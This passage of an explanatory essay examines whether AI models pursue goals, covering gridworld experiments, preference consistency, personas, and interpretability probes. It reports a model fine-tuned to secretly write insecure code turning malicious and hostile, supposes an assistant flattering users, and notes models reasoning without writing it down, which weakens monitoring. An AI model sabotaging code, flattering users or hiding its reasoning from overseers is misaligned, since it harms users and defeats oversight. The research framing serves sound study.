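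The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. One goal, the one in the prompt, therefore explains nearly everything the model did on this grid, and a tendency left over from training explains much of the rest. An observer who saw only the version with the door could not have distinguished the tendency from the goal, because picking up the key there was a step towards the goal.

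### Consistent preferences and inconsistent mistakes

Another approach is to test whether a model's choices are consistent, without first giving it a goal. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, examines whether the preferences models state across many scenarios fit a single utility function. The fit improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models are developing their own value systems, not merely repeating opinions, and that steering them may take more than adjusting their outward behaviour.

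The finding has other possible explanations. A weak model that misunderstands half the questions will answer inconsistently whatever its preferences, so some of the improvement in consistency may come from better comprehension. The answers may also reflect the preferences of a persona rather than those of the network. A good novelist can answer consistently as a miser without being one, and a network that writes as a consistent assistant would likewise appear to have a utility function.

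The way a question is asked can also make a model appear to have a preference. Suppose a model has no view on whether a town should save its park or its library, but tends to choose whichever option comes first. It may choose the park 70 times out of 100 when the park comes first, but only 30 times out of 100 when the library does. A test that always listed the park first would record a preference for the park. Even if researchers vary the order, they can't use a question that allows only two answers to distinguish a model that values both equally from one that, like Wentworth's committee, has no ranking of them.

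A model's stated preferences also may not guide its actions. Researchers could test this by giving the model a budget and several ways to spend it, then blocking the easiest way to help the park. If the model found another way, its stated preference would look more like a motive.

A system's mistakes can also be evidence of whether it has a goal. In 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* asked whether AI systems that fail will be systematically pursuing unintended goals or will be a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal. Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest flight 100 times and gets it wrong 30 times. If the 30 mistakes are spread across a dozen airlines, no hidden goal is needed to explain them. If 28 are bookings with the same airline, the mistakes are systematic, but the cause may not be a goal, because that airline may simply be at the top of the page.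 Moving it to the bottom would test this, since an agent that wanted to favour the airline would scroll down to find it.

The amount of scatter in an agent's errors also matters for safety. Scattered errors can still do serious damage, but they are unlikely to add up to a plan. However, scattered errors in a task don't rule out a goal that the agent had no chance to pursue in that task.

### Personas and narrow training

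According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's researchers try to develop "the ideal persona" for Claude, and they have published a "persona selection model". In this model, pretraining supplies many possible characters, and post-training selects and refines one. If this is right, developers who reward an answer also change which character the AI takes on.

The most striking evidence for this comes from narrow fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. This broader change did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

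The model learned to write flawed code in both cases, so that habit alone can't have caused the change. The persona account explains it naturally, since someone who secretly puts flaws in other people's programs is probably malicious, while someone who supplies them to a class is being helpful. A patchwork could produce the same result only if tendencies in quite different contexts shared some part that training had altered, and that shared part would be close to what others call a persona.

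Still, the shift is far from complete. In experiments by Askin and colleagues, most answers in other subjects did not change. The shift can also stay hidden until a particular prompt brings it out, as it did after corrective training. The persona a user meets therefore depends partly on context, as it would if the system were a patchwork. Lee and colleagues' pooling model allows for such mixtures, because several personas can influence the same output.

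Inferring a network's goals from one persona's conduct is risky. When an assistant refuses to help with a crime, we learn something about that assistant, but the same weights may also be able to produce a character that would help. To predict what a product will do, we need to know which characters its prompts, memory and users are likely to bring out.

### What interpretability adds

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, could help where several goals fit the same behaviour. Arghal and colleagues used it to check how GPT-OSS-20B represented its surroundings. They trained a small second network, called a probe, to predict what each square of the grid contained from the model's internal activity. With activity recorded before the model began its written reasoning, the probe was right about 75 per cent of the time, and its estimates of the goal's position were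 less than two squares off on average.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with this decoded map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on an imprecise representation of the grid. But some matches would occur by chance, since there were only four directions and often more than one good move. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, perhaps because the probe's output was always a single square for the goal, even when the model's own representation was vague.

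After the model reasoned, the probes' accuracy about the grid fell to 60 per cent, but a similar probe for the model's plans identified its next move 66 per cent of the time, up from 42 per cent. The model seems to have gone from representing the grid to preparing an action, so whether a search finds its goal might depend on when someone looks.

A network may not use the information that a probe can read from it. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the information, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, at certain other positions. So they have not yet shown that the map they decoded guides the model's moves.

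Larger models make this work harder and more urgent. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

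Part of Anthropic's reason is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model doesn't write down why it did something, an investigator has to look for the reason in its internal activity or infer it from experiments on its behaviour.

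Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces one for Claude, and explains that the output of earlier tools was still too complex to understand without further interpretation. Lindsey thinks translating activity this way is more tractable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but does not think they are reliable enough to be its main defence.

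Suppose such a tool produced the words "the user will like this" whenever the assistant praised a weak business plan. This would favour the account in which the assistant seeks approval, but the words might describe a prediction that has no influence on the praise. Researchers could suppress the activity behind those words and see whether the assistant also stopped flattering users about their poems and agreeing with their arithmetic mistakes. If all three habits weakened together, one internal state would explain them, which we would expect if the assistant had one goal or one persona. If only the praise for business plans changed, the patchwork would be the better description. Repeating the experiment while the same network wrote as a stern examiner would help show whether the state belonged to the assistant persona or to the whole network.
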